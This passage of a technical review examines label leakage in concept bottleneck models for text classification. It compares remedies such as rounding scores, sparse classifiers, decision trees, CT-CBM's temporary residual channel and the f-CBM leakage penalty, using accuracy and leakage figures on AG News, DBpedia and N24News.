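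Rounding a soft score to yes or no is the simplest fix on the classifier's side, and it needs no new annotation. It removes the information carried by small differences between scores, such as 0.71 and 0.74. In the CUB audit, that information accounted for only about a quarter of the accuracy above the baseline.

Hard scores can still reveal the class because the classifier uses all of them together. Four yes-or-no answers can form 16 patterns, enough to give each of DBpedia's 14 classes its own. If an annotator identifies an entry as being about an athlete and answers unclear questions with whatever is typical of athletes, its answers will tend towards the athlete pattern, which the classifier can learn to recognise.

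A stricter design also fits the classifier to true concept values, as in independent training. This would solve the coin-flip example, because the classifier would learn that the concepts are useless, but leakage remains a problem when the concepts are informative. Suppose each of five concepts matches the label 60% of the time, independently of the others once the label is known. A majority vote over the true values is right 68.3% of the time. If the annotator is correct on 60% of texts and copies the label on the rest, each score matches the label 76% of the time. The same vote is then right 90.7% of the time, because the scores leak the label even though the classifier was fitted to true values.

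Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to keep soft information separate. They first fit a tree to the true yes-or-no concepts, which sorts the training examples into groups that the tree can't usefully divide further. Within each group, they fit a second tree that can also use the scorer's probabilities for the concepts that defined the group. Both trees have the same minimum group size, so a new split can't result from allowing smaller groups. They estimate leakage by how much each new split reduces uncertainty about the label. A reader can see which predictions depend on leakage, and the scorer needs no retraining, but the method requires true concept values for the training data.

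### Sparse classifiers

A sparse classifier uses only a few concepts, usually because a penalty pushes the other weights to zero. This limits how much leaked information it can combine. In the coin-flip example, using one score instead of eleven lowers accuracy from 92.2% to 70%.

Sparsity doesn't favour faithful scores, however. Suppose a faithful score matches the label 65% of the time and a leaky score for an irrelevant concept matches it 70% of the time. A classifier limited to one score will use the leaky one. For a related reason, limiting the Number of Contributing Concepts did little to help De Santis and colleagues' class-conditioned bottleneck.

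### A residual channel during training

CT-CBM, a text classifier that Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, uses a residual channel temporarily. It starts with a fine-tuned language model such as BERT and a list of candidate concepts. It ranks each candidate by how much it matters to BERT's predictions and how easily a linear rule can detect it in BERT's internal representation. The concept scorer and a sparse classifier then train together with a residual layer that runs from BERT's representation straight to the label. During training, the prediction is

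prediction = classifier(concept scores) + residual(text representation).

The residual layer can supply information that the concepts lack, so encoding that information in the concept scores does less to improve predictions. CT-CBM adds concepts until the model performs at least 95% as well without the layer as with it, and then discards the layer.

With BERT, this produced 90.6% accuracy on news topics from 12 concepts, compared with 91.0% for BERT itself. On DBpedia it reached 99.5% from 18 concepts. Bhan and colleagues interpret such results as evidence that the concept set is nearly complete. Leakage would have the same effect, because leaky scores let the version without the residual layer catch up sooner, so the stopping rule can't be used to distinguish leakage from a nearly complete concept set.

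Later measurements suggest that CT-CBM may leak label information. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped design CT-CBM, adapted it to a different underlying network and found high leakage on both text datasets they tested. On N24News, a dataset of news articles with photographs, replacing CT-CBM's scores with the reference values made it less accurate. Bhan and colleagues had reported the opposite for text alone, with corrections raising accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8% on news topics and from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres. The data and networks differ, so the results don't directly conflict.

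### Penalising leakage during training

Moreau and colleagues propose their own system, f-CBM, which penalises leakage as the concept scorer learns. For each concept, with score S, reference value C and label Y, the penalty is

L_leak = ([I(S;Y) − I(C;Y)] / H(Y))².

This is Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task leakage, squared instead of cut off at zero. To make it usable in training, they estimate the information with smooth density curves, so a small change in a score produces a small change in the penalty. They also replace the linear classifier with one that can learn a curve for each concept, which reduces how much the scores must compensate for a classifier that is too simple.

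The table gives their results on the two text datasets with the smaller of two networks. Leakage is the original concepts-task measure, averaged over the concepts.

| Bottleneck | AG News accuracy | AG News leakage | DBpedia accuracy | DBpedia leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 86.6% | 0.028 | 97.3% | 0.027 |
| Joint training, no remedy | 91.0% | 0.212 | 99.2% | 0.383 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.244 | 99.3% | 0.448 |
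| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.005 | 99.2% | 0.003 |

The paper's figures for the independent bottleneck are identical on DBpedia and N24News, so one set may be a copying error. CT-CBM's leakage on DBpedia fell to 0.089 with the larger network, which suggests that the leakage depends heavily on the setup.

On N24News, adding the penalty reduced leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.2% to 98.0%. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, although the concept should be equally irrelevant to all three. By the end, the scores for the three topics were nearly the same. f-CBM was also the only system in the comparison that kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts.

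These are the most encouraging figures for any remedy on text, but models rather than people produced the reference concept values. If those values already leak the label, I(C;Y) is too high, and a scorer can leak the same amount without being penalized. Because the difference is squared, the penalty also rises when the scores carry less label information than the contaminated references. The correction tests have the same weakness, since replacing a score with a contaminated reference value can raise accuracy by adding information about the label.

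The penalty also uses the marginal form of leakage, so a scorer's random mistakes can hide its copying of the label.

### What can help when the scores already exist

If a language model has already scored the texts and nobody can retrain it, some of these designs are no longer available.

| Design | Usable with existing scores? | Needs true concept values? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to hard scores | Yes | No |
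| Sparse classifier | Yes | No |
| Classifier fitted to true values | Yes | Yes |
| Ragkousis and Parbhoo's trees | Yes, if the scores include probabilities | Yes |
| Permanent residual channel | Yes | No |
| L_int and L_mono | Yes, to train the classifier and a residual channel | Yes |
| CT-CBM's temporary residual channel | No, because its purpose is to change how the scorer learns | Reference values for training |
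| f-CBM's leakage penalty | No, because it trains the scorer | Reference values for training |

L_mono works with fixed scores because Verghese and colleagues designed it to adjust only the residual channel and the classifier, not the concept scorer.

A permanent residual channel can help even without true concept values. Suppose an annotator's answers partly copy its guess of the label, and the classifier receives that guess as a separate input. The copied part of each answer then adds no new information, so giving weight to irrelevant concepts doesn't improve the classifier's predictions. However, the classifier may rely mostly on the guess. A channel with access to the whole text can also take over information that belongs to the named concepts, which would make a concept such as food look less important than it is. Ragkousis and Parbhoo criticise residual channels partly because their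 contents are hard to interpret and not necessarily separate from the known concepts.

The designs in the table that work with existing scores change only how much the classifier relies on a contaminated score; they do not correct it. A review that never mentions the service will still have a service score, and a person reading the explanation will still see it.

### Which uses can tolerate leakage

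Leakage does little harm if the only goal is to predict the label and the annotator will score new texts in the same way. Accuracy on recent texts that the model can't have memorised is then a fair test. But an ordinary classifier is simpler and may be just as accurate, so there is little reason to use a bottleneck for this purpose.

An explanation can be incomplete as long as the reader knows that it is. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free bottleneck with the same incomplete concepts would explain no more and predict worse. This is persuasive for a model with a visible residual channel, since a reader can be told that the named concepts account for, say, half of a prediction, but not when the extra information sits inside a score called "food quality", because the reader will take it for a fact about the food.

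A faithful-looking explanation doesn't ensure that people can correct the scores effectively. A designer who expects people to make corrections should test the ones they are likely to make, changing only a few concepts at a time and using values that people supplied. The CUB results show that an improvement after correcting every concept isn't enough.

Conclusions about which concepts matter are the most sensitive to leakage, because leakage can change the relative sizes of the classifier's weights even if the predictions stay accurate. Rounding and sparsity can't correct the weights, because a classifier fitted to leaky scores will still give more weight to the concepts that leak the most. Fitting the classifier to true concept values removes this bias but requires the human annotation that the language model was supposed to replace.
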